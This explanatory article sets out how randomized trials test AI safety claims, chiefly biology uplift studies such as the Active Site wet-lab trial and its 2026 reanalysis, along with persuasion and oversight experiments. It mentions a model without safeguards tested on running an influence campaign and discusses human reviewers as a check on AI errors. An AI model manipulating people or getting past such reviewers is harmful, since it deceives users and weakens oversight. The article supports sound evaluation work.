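# Clinical trial safeguards for experiments on how people use AI

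## Which AI safety claims rest on experiments with people?

A safety claim is a statement by a developer, evaluator or government that an AI system's risk is above or below some level. Many safety claims are partly about people, for example that a chatbot gives an amateur no real help towards a biological weapon, that it does not shift political opinions, or that the person supervising an AI system will notice its mistakes. Researchers test such claims by comparing people who use the AI system with people who do not. In AI policy, an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes what people can do is usually called a human uplift study. Most such studies borrow the design of medicine's randomized controlled trial (a trial, for short), in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who goes to the comparison group.

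The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK government's AI safety institute uses it for the help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one version of a model to the next. The word also implies a gain, though a chatbot's effect on its user may be zero or negative.

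### Why a test of the model alone falls short

The cheapest way to assess a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that the model answers by itself. To act competently with a model's help, a person also has to ask the right question, recognize a good reply among bad ones, and use it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that current evaluation methods mostly compare AI systems with each other, and that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly.

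A benchmark overstates a danger if people cannot draw out what the model knows, and understates it if people can learn more from hours of conversation, with several models checking one another, than from a single question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models alone and to novices assisted by models. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models alone scored 0.492 out of 1 and the assisted novices 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the assisted novices did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. This second result deserves some suspicion, because a few participants found exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers cut that part of the study short.

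Red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model, involves people but usually lacks a comparison group. If an expert produces an alarming plan with a model's help, nobody knows what the same expert would have produced with a search engine.

### Four kinds of experiment

Some experiments test whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. Participants attempt work that an attacker would need to do, or a harmless stand-in for it, with or without an AI system, and graders score the results. Biology is the most common subject. Six of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners concerned biology or biological risk, and others dealt with cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine.

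Persuasion experiments measure changes in belief. Participants state their view before and after talking with a chatbot that either argues for a position or discusses something unrelated, and researchers compare how far opinions moved in the two groups. Simulated participants are a weak substitute for people, as Anthropic found in September 2026 when it tested whether a version of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, because the test appeared too easy to be informative and its targets were simulated people.

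Emotional reliance takes longer to study. Participants use a chatbot over days or weeks. Researchers vary the amount of use or the chatbot's behaviour, and measure loneliness, time spent with the chatbot or signs of dependence. These trials mainly concern harm to users rather than their abilities, so "uplift" is an awkward label. *Principles and Guidelines* instead uses "AI evaluation RCT", which covers any trial of the effect of AI access on behaviour, performance or wellbeing.

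Developers rely on human reviewers as a safeguard to catch an AI system's errors and misconduct. To test this safeguard, researchers give reviewers work with known faults, provide some of them with a tool or an AI assistant, and count the faults they find. While outside experts and Anthropic staff were probing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while users who did not carried the errors forward. It is unclear from this observation whether the habit of challenging the model made the difference or the expertise that usually comes with it. An experiment could separate the two by teaching the habit to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers.

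### An example: novices and biology questions

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems entirely at a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest set.

Each group in such an experiment is called an arm. Participants in the treatment arm could use a range of language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The control condition, which researchers compare the treatment against, was the ordinary internet without language models. Control participants had to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI summaries, and the study platform logged every call to its own models. Zhang and colleagues could not rule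 out that someone used a chatbot elsewhere, though they point out that most participants on the written tasks worked on site for hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Every effect is measured relative to the control condition, so the models would have looked more dangerous if the control arm had also gone without the internet.

An outcome is what researchers measure in every participant, and the main outcome here was accuracy. Participants in the control arm answered about 5% of questions correctly, and those in the treatment arm answered over 17% correctly.

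That gap can be expressed as an effect size in several ways. The difference is about 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 and describe the assisted novices as that many times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They are 5/95, or 0.053, in the control arm and, at exactly 17% accuracy, 17/83, or 0.205, in the treatment arm. The ratio of those odds is 3.9, and a treatment accuracy just under 18% brings it to 4.16. Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of percentages always exaggerates the effect, slightly when success is rare and badly when success is common.

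A different set of 57 people would have produced a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of the study. The interval around the odds ratio of 4.16 runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If control accuracy stays at 5%, those limits correspond to a treatment accuracy of roughly 12% and 27%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the whole interval lies well above it, so there is little statistical doubt about the direction of the effect but considerable doubt about its size. The interval accounts only for chance, not for problems such as control participants secretly using a chatbot.

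A p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the treatment made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, although *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for announcing a new causal effect. Zhang and colleagues report no p-value with their main result, but a 95% interval that excludes 1 usually corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. They do give p-values for what participants wrote. Access to models raised the share of responses with a major error correction by 37 percentage points (p = 0.010, adjusted for the number of comparisons). The share showing independent research rose by 9 percentage points (adjusted p = 0.381).

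The interval for the independent research result runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 28. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction, and they don't show that models left such research unchanged. Mistaking an inconclusive result for no effect does more damage in a safety claim, where "no statistically significant uplift" may describe a harmless model or a study too small to detect the harm.

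Accuracy varied considerably between problem sets. On a test of practical virology, novices using language models scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for the control arm and 0.222 for experts working without the models. On a long virology design task, the control arm scored slightly higher, 0.582 against 0.534, but the difference was well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving every participant the key scientific paper left little room for the models to help.

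Only part of the study was a randomized trial. In that part, 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds were randomly assigned to an arm and did the coding tasks and the long virology task. The other ten participants, whose degrees were mostly in subjects such as English, film and psychology, alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern. These ten supplied the results for six of the eight problem sets, including the practical virology test. Alternation has the advantage that each person serves as their own comparison, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. The on-screen problems also could not show whether novices can do the physical work, which a separate eight-week laboratory trial examined.

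### The four safeguards in brief

Random assignment places participants in arms by chance alone, so the arms differ in skill, motivation and prior knowledge only by chance. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how large those differences are likely to be.

Covariate adjustment makes the estimated effect of a treatment more precise by accounting for differences between participants recorded before the treatment, such as prior skill. Researchers choose which differences to adjust for in advance because, after seeing the results, they could pick the ones that give the answer they prefer.

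Blinding keeps participants, assessors or analysts from knowing who is in which arm. Zhang and colleagues could not blind their participants because no placebo exists for a language model. They acknowledge that people's beliefs about the treatment may have affected the results (an expectancy effect).

Registration is a dated public record of a study's plan, made before the data are collected. It names the primary outcome, the one measurement that will test the main question. Without this record, a researcher with eight problem sets and several ways to score them could choose the most striking result afterwards and present it as the planned one.

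### From a result to a decision

The large developers have published safety frameworks, policies that name levels of dangerous capability in advance and attach protective measures to them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts by identifying such levels, which the previous version defined as those at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels named High and Critical, and Anthropic's equivalent framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Legislators now rely on model evaluations too. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations.

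Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend closely on facts about people. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The CB-1 definition is close to the outline of a human uplift study, with a population, a treatment and an outcome, but it has no measure of how much help is "significant". Gupta et al. (2026) observe that existing evaluations of this risk differ in their definitions of a non-expert, the threats they cover, what they compare the model with and how they reach a verdict. They propose a procedure that sets the eligibility of participants, the scope of the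 threat and the statistical estimate in separate steps.

Developers often decide on safeguards based on which risks they cannot rule out. When Anthropic first tightened its safeguards against weapons development, it called the step precautionary because results on its evaluations had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. In its September card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but said it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. It said it had been conservative in treating earlier models as having these capabilities. These judgments affect who can use a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is available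 to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organizations that apply for access.

This policy also weakens the case for another trial, because new evidence about the threshold changes little once a developer has assumed the model crossed it and put the safeguards in place. Anthropic states in its September card that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the mitigations already exist, and that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

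The card lists uplift trials among the methods used for Mythos 5.1, but the human results it reports come from other designs. Experts in biology and chemistry used the model to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams with a plant pathologist from the teams without one. Every team had the model, so there was no control arm. The card reports the participants' opinions instead, and seven of nine judged the task impossible without the model.

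Anthropic kept this approach for the next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentator's review of the November card, quotes company figures showing that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. These are informed guesses about what would have happened without the model, which is what a control arm measures. People who have just spent 16 hours with a tool are poorly placed to judge how they would have managed without it. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not said clearly what higher number would have changed the verdict.

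OpenAI's recent system cards lead with capability levels, which don't by themselves show whether people took part in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* treats GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry, and in September OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Outside testers add some evidence from people. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio judged that the model gave experts meaningful help with sensitive biological tasks, though it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, which is by definition an effect on people.

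AI developers have rarely published trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial. It tested how well people could plan to acquire a bioweapon, with 8 to 10 people in each group.

### How large the field is

Interviews by Paskov and colleagues give the best description of the wider field. In July and August 2025 they spoke with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies, out of 53 they approached. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomized. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven aimed at least in part to find out whether a language model could help an attacker cause the most serious harm. Most teams recruited people they could easily reach, through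 partner organizations, social media or direct approaches, so their participants may differ from the people a safety claim is about.

These figures cover only studies by people who agreed to be interviewed, and each interviewee could suggest others to approach. Most worked at American institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more, so the sample provides little evidence about what developers do internally. Nine of the 16 studies were public and four were under review. The interviewees did not expect to publish the remaining three, for security or commercial reasons. Such reasons can be sound, since a detailed account of how novices succeeded at a dangerous task might help others do the same, but outsiders cannot check safety claims that rest on unpublished results.

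## What does a safety study run like a clinical trial look like?

In the summer of 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site tested whether language models help beginners do hands-on biology. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half could use language models, and the rest had only the ordinary internet. Outsiders can check this trial more closely than most because the team published its plans, its analysis code and the program that assigned people to groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, the results and what changed along the way.

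The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, provided part of the money. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, and staff at several AI companies helped with the design. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

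### The tasks and the main question

The tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence: pipetting (measuring very small volumes), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. The materials were low-risk, the virus was harmless, and the team chose tasks that did not form one real procedure. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

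The primary outcome was success at all three middle tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that all three were required because someone who fails at any one cannot make a virus from start to finish. The measure is demanding because a participant who managed two tasks counts the same as one who managed none.

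### From recruitment to assignment

The team advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and they had to agree to be assigned to either arm. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. They were new to the techniques but did not represent the general public, so a safety claim about people with no scientific education would need different participants.

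Everyone then took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The course covered prompting, uploading images and dealing with invented answers, and it used no examples from the study's tasks. Participants were assigned to arms after the course, so instructors could not teach one arm better than the other. If only the AI arm had taken it, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the models with that of the teaching.

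An independent statistician assigned participants to the study arms using a computer program. The program starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same list of assignments. A researcher who wanted a particular result could try many seeds and keep one that put the most capable people in the AI arm. Active Site prevented this by registering in advance the times at which it would take its seeds from a public randomness beacon. A beacon that follows the specification from NIST, the US standards institute, issues a new 512-bit random string at regular intervals, such as once a minute. Nobody can know the string beforehand, and anyone can later rerun the program to confirm the list.

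The program assigned people separately within the morning and afternoon sessions, because bench space was limited. It put 77 in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm. The statistician loaded the list of assignments directly into the trial's database, so the staff could not see it.

The arms were similar on most measures. On a 30-point scale of laboratory experience, the AI arm averaged 5.0 and the control arm 4.4. Twelve people in the AI arm and three in the control arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, but chance will produce some gaps like this when researchers compare many traits. One weakness is that participants filled in the "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after several days of working with or without the models, and took a test of nonverbal reasoning at the end of the study. Using the models could by then have changed people's confidence or their opinion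 of language models, though not their age or degree.

### Keeping the treatment in one arm

Participants worked only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the study supplied. In the control arm, device and network filters blocked every language-model tool the team knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. People in both arms could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from a human expert.

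Participants in the AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, alone or in combination. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions. The results therefore reflect how much the underlying models can help, and an ordinary customer might have received less help.

Filters at the laboratory cannot stop a participant from opening a chatbot at home. The team forbade all participants from studying outside sessions and barred the control arm from using language models at all. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used one, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven did not answer. Excluding the four who admitted using one changed no conclusion. Trialists call it contamination when control participants receive the treatment, and it usually makes the treatment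 look less effective than it is. The true number may be higher than four, because people who break a rule have a reason not to mention it.

### Two names for every participant

The participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, but the team hid who had one from nearly everyone else. Each participant had a pseudonym for everyday use, such as "Wise Wolf", and a secret four-letter code used only to label samples. Two coordinators who knew which arm each participant was in collected and delivered the samples, and took no part in designing the study, assessing outcomes or analysing data. The assessors received samples from both arms mixed together in batches, so they could not tell which arm a sample came from by when it arrived.

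These precautions were necessary because the two arms worked in separate spaces, so an assessor who could match a code to a face could have worked out which arm that participant was in. Instruments also did most of the measuring, against fixed thresholds, so assessors had less room to mark generously than they would with an essay.

### A registered plan and a later analysis plan

The team registered its plan on AsPredicted, a public registry, before any participant began. It registered a more detailed statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which arm. This second plan specifies the tests, the groups to analyse and how to handle missing data.

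The analysis plan follows a framework that drug regulators use, organized around the estimand, an exact statement of the effect to be estimated. The main estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of participants who complete all three core tasks. The definition also has to cover people who leave or break the rules, so Hong and colleagues kept everyone in their assigned arm and counted dropouts as not having finished. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates how access to language models changes the success rate of a group of novices, including those who give up.

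A supporting analysis covered only participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. An independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which arm each person was in, and it selected 128 people, 64 in each arm. These participants may be more like determined attackers. But a helpful or frustrating chatbot could affect who persists, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

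### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the control arm.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
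| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values are one-sided. Each is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the AI arm as the one observed, so it is high when that arm does slightly worse. The team registered this choice in advance. A one-sided test suits a study designed only to find out whether AI helps, but it also makes significance easier to reach. For cell culture, a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

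The interval around the primary result is wide, partly because far fewer people finished than the team assumed when it chose the sample size. Given the control arm's 6.6% success rate, the upper limit corresponds to about 17% of novices finishing with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does little to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

Of the individual tasks, cell culture showed the strongest sign that AI helped. Participants in the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 who kept attending, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). Among all 153 participants, the difference missed the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to the models "did improve cell culture performance",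 which is stronger than their main analysis supports.

In a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted the trial's outcome. On average they expected 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the control arm to complete the core tasks, overestimating both the help from AI and what novices could do without it. They also judged that a future trial finding a fivefold effect would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such predictions make it hard to claim afterwards that everyone had expected the result, and they connect a laboratory success rate to the risk that policymakers care about.

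### The pooled estimate

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, the team ran an unplanned analysis, fitting one statistical model to all five tasks. The model allowed the effect of AI to vary by task and skill to vary by participant, and it used the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

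The team compared four versions of the model and chose one based on how well each predicted held-out data. The other versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which makes it less likely that the team picked a version for its flattering result. The word "typical" is harder to justify, because it means generalizing from five tasks, one of them a warm-up, to a whole category. The tasks also weren't independent experiments, since participants chose what to work on and only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production.

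A second unplanned analysis split four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the paper's count, and at 16 of 17 in Active Site's summary. But people had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an arm that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. The 22 comparisons therefore provide far fewer than 22 independent pieces of evidence. Still, the pattern is consistent with the models helping people start tasks more than finish them.

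### What changed along the way

Hong and colleagues disclose all the changes below in their paper, but mostly in the methods section, so someone who reads only the abstract would miss most of them. The changes differ mainly in what the team could have known when it made each one.

| Change | When | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An easier standard for moving on from pipetting | Second day | Little concern: it applied to both arms and left the definition of success alone |
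| A smaller required quantity in the cloning task | Before the first sample | As good as fixed in advance |
| Two new models for the AI arm | Sessions 28 and 35 of 39 | Alters what the treatment was, but not the fairness of the comparison |
| A different statistical test | After the start, before unblinding | Justified for the primary outcome, and unfavourable to a positive finding |
| A lower success threshold for virus production | After data collection, before unblinding | The most delicate change, because it affects the primary outcome |
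| The pooled estimate and the step-by-step regression | After the trial, outside the plan | Useful for forming hypotheses, and labelled as post hoc or exploratory |

The new models were GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1, which the AI arm received on 18 August with five sessions left. In a drug trial, switching to a new formulation in the sixth week would be a serious departure from the protocol. In this study, the team had defined the treatment as access to the current models of three companies, so updates were part of the design. The result therefore describes a changing set of models rather than any single one, and the last model added had little time to affect it.

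The registered plan specified a z-test, which compares two percentages using an approximation that is unreliable when successes are rare. The analysis plan replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly. The switch made no practical difference to the primary outcome, where the z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759. For cell culture, though, the simplest form of the z-test gives about 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and Fisher's test gives 0.059. Successes at cell culture were plentiful, so the stated reason for the switch does not apply there, but keeping the z-test for that task would have let the team report a significant result.

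The threshold for virus production is harder to judge. After the trial ended, the team cut the amount that counted as success to a fifth of the original. It explained that participants had received too little material to reach the original amount and that staff results had guided the new one. The team was still blind, so it could not have chosen a threshold to favour one arm, but it could have seen how many participants overall would pass at each level. Because only nine people completed all three tasks, moving two or three across the threshold could still noticeably change the ratio. The paper gives success rates only at the lower threshold, so readers cannot see whether the change mattered.

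### The 2026 reanalysis

Before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as METR notes. Yet novices with access to o3 and rival models did little better in the trial than novices without them, and the reason is unclear. The obstacle may have been tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits that explanation. The participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although those who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture. Another possibility is that the models gave bad advice.

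Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence for bad advice. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Participants first choose components and a method at a computer, then carry out the work at the bench. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 then completed the task. On these figures, about one in five of those with the right materials succeeded at the bench, and lack of practical skill looked like the main barrier.

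But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. The reanalysis instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt, according to the notebook. By this measure, 27 people had used the wrong components, including the four the original coding had already marked as wrong. Another four had the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the earlier figure.

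This is persuasive as a correction to the record of one step, because the notebooks show what people did, whereas a request for materials shows only what they had available. It also weakens an argument some readers had drawn from the trial. If 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with a plan that could not work, their failure is little evidence of how hard the bench work was. The original paper had already noted that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for this task, and the reanalysis shows how much that may have mattered.

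The recoding does not change the trial's result, which is that 12 people in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm completed the cloning task. The counts of 56 and 29 cover only the AI arm. Uplift is a difference between arms, so these counts cannot show whether the models led to more or fewer planning errors than web searches did.

The 41% success rate comes from the 29 people who had a correct plan, and the others might not have done as well with one. The trial assigned people to its two arms at random, but it did not randomly choose who would have a correct plan. These 29 may have been more careful, better at questioning the models or more knowledgeable, and any of those traits could also help in the lab. If the other 31 people who requested materials had done equally well with a correct plan, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. If none of those 31 had succeeded, the total would have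 stayed at 12. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the success rate "could be as high as" 41% and that nobody can know whether the people with wrong plans would have failed anyway.

The analysts also made their choices after the result was known. They picked this step partly because they expected language models to do well at it, and they decided to count the last attempt, which could misclassify someone who started with a good plan and abandoned it. Because they read the chat transcripts, they could not be blind to which arm a participant was in. SecureBio had also taken a public position. Nine days earlier, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) had argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a protection, and Mak is an author of both pieces. The notebook count could still be right, but these are reasons to have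 a second team code the same notebooks, from both arms, without seeing the transcripts.

For a safety claim, the reason for a result matters almost as much as the result. If poor manual skill held the novices back, the trial's reassuring result might hold for years, but if faulty advice did, it may hold only until the models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Such a trial could also show whether better advice leads to better lab work if it registered "used a workable plan" as an outcome in advance and scored it the same way in both arms.

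## What does random assignment settle, and what breaks it when the treatment is an AI system?

In the Active Site trial, chance decided which novices could use language models. It did not decide which of them ended up with a workable plan, so only the comparison between the two arms can support a causal claim. Comparisons also mislead when people choose AI for themselves. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that instructors who are keen on AI are most likely to adopt an AI tutor. Their classes would differ from other classes even if the tutor did nothing.

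### Equal on average

Every participant has two possible results, one with the AI system and one without. The system's effect on that person is the difference between the two, which nobody can observe because each person is in only one arm of the trial. A trial estimates the average effect instead. If assignment is random, the control arm is a random sample of all participants, so its average result is a fair estimate of how the AI arm would have done without AI.

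Random assignment makes the arms equal only on average. If 20 people, ten of them skilled, are randomly split into two arms of ten, each arm gets exactly five skilled people only 34% of the time. About 18% of the time, one arm gets at least seven. Random assignment favours neither arm, so these imbalances cancel out over many repetitions. They also shrink as trials grow. With 200 people, 100 of them skilled, a split of 70 to 30 would occur less than once in ten million assignments.

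The confidence interval allows for chance imbalances between the arms, including imbalances in traits that nobody recorded. Its width depends on how much results vary among people in the same arm, and differences in skill and motivation contribute to that variation. A critic therefore cannot dismiss a trial merely by naming a trait that might have differed by chance.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR with a result that almost nobody expected. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Because developers listed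 the tasks before assignment, AI could not influence which tasks counted. Some earlier studies had measured output in lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done.

Developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. If the study had only surveyed the developers, it would have reported a benefit.

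Random assignment also happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the forecasts developers made before assignment. The raw gap was 34%, and adjusting for those forecasts reduced it to 19%. The difference in difficulty was within what chance would normally produce, and the wide interval fairly reflects how much such chance differences can matter among 246 tasks.

### Hiding the next assignment

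A random list protects a trial only if nobody can influence who gets which assignment. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI arm may, without meaning to, save it for a promising applicant and ask a doubtful one to come back tomorrow. People are then no longer matched to places at random, even though the list itself is random. Allocation concealment prevents this by keeping each assignment hidden until the participant has irrevocably joined. It is impossible with strict alternation between arms, because anyone can work out what comes next.

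Concealment, unlike blinding, ends at the moment of assignment, so it is possible even when participants will see at once whether they have a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state which software made the assignments, what seed it used, who ran it, when it ran relative to enrolment and how the list was hidden. It describes poor documentation of these steps as a leading source of bias.

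Researchers who already know that a trait matters can limit chance imbalance in it by using stratified assignment, which means sorting people by the trait and then assigning them at random within each group. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stratifying by expertise in the subject and by experience with AI. For trials with fewer than 500 participants, it also recommends assigning people in blocks, which are small batches with a fixed number of places in each arm. With blocks of four, two places for each arm, the arms within a group never differ by more than two people.

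Blocks weaken concealment, though, because a staff member who has seen the first three assignments in a block of four knows the fourth. In a drug trial with a placebo, staff usually cannot see the assignments, but in an AI trial anyone can see who has a chatbot. Varying the block size makes guessing harder. Assigning everyone at once, as Hong and colleagues did with their 153 participants, removes the problem, but this is possible only if recruiting can finish before the study starts.

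### Counting people where chance put them

After random assignment, some people in the AI arm ignore the chatbot and some in the control arm find one to use. Dropping these people, or moving them to the arm they behaved like, undoes the random assignment. If the weakest participants in the AI arm give up on the chatbot and researchers exclude them, the remaining AI arm will be stronger on average than the control arm. Intention-to-treat analysis, which Active Site used, avoids this by counting everyone in the arm they were assigned to. It estimates the effect of having access to the chatbot, which may be much smaller than the effect of using it.

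*One Click Away*, on a two-year school experiment with Khan Academy's AI tutor Khanmigo, reports the effects of both assignment and active use. Assignment to the tutor raised mathematics achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and when they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils are within one standard deviation of the average.) Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. The implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 standard deviations.

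To estimate the effect of use, researchers usually divide the effect of assignment by the change in use that assignment produced. If assignment led to half a year's worth of full participation on average, an effect of 0.07 becomes 0.14. Statisticians call the result the complier average causal effect, because it describes the people whose use depended on their assignment. The division is valid only if assignment affects results solely through use.

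*Principles and Guidelines* makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and uses the complier effect as a check on it. For a safety claim, the complier effect may be more relevant. A determined attacker who has a chatbot will use it, so a small effect of access among half-interested volunteers offers little reassurance.

### When the control arm uses AI

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed that patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually cannot get the experimental drug. Control participants in an AI trial, however, can often open a chatbot in another tab.

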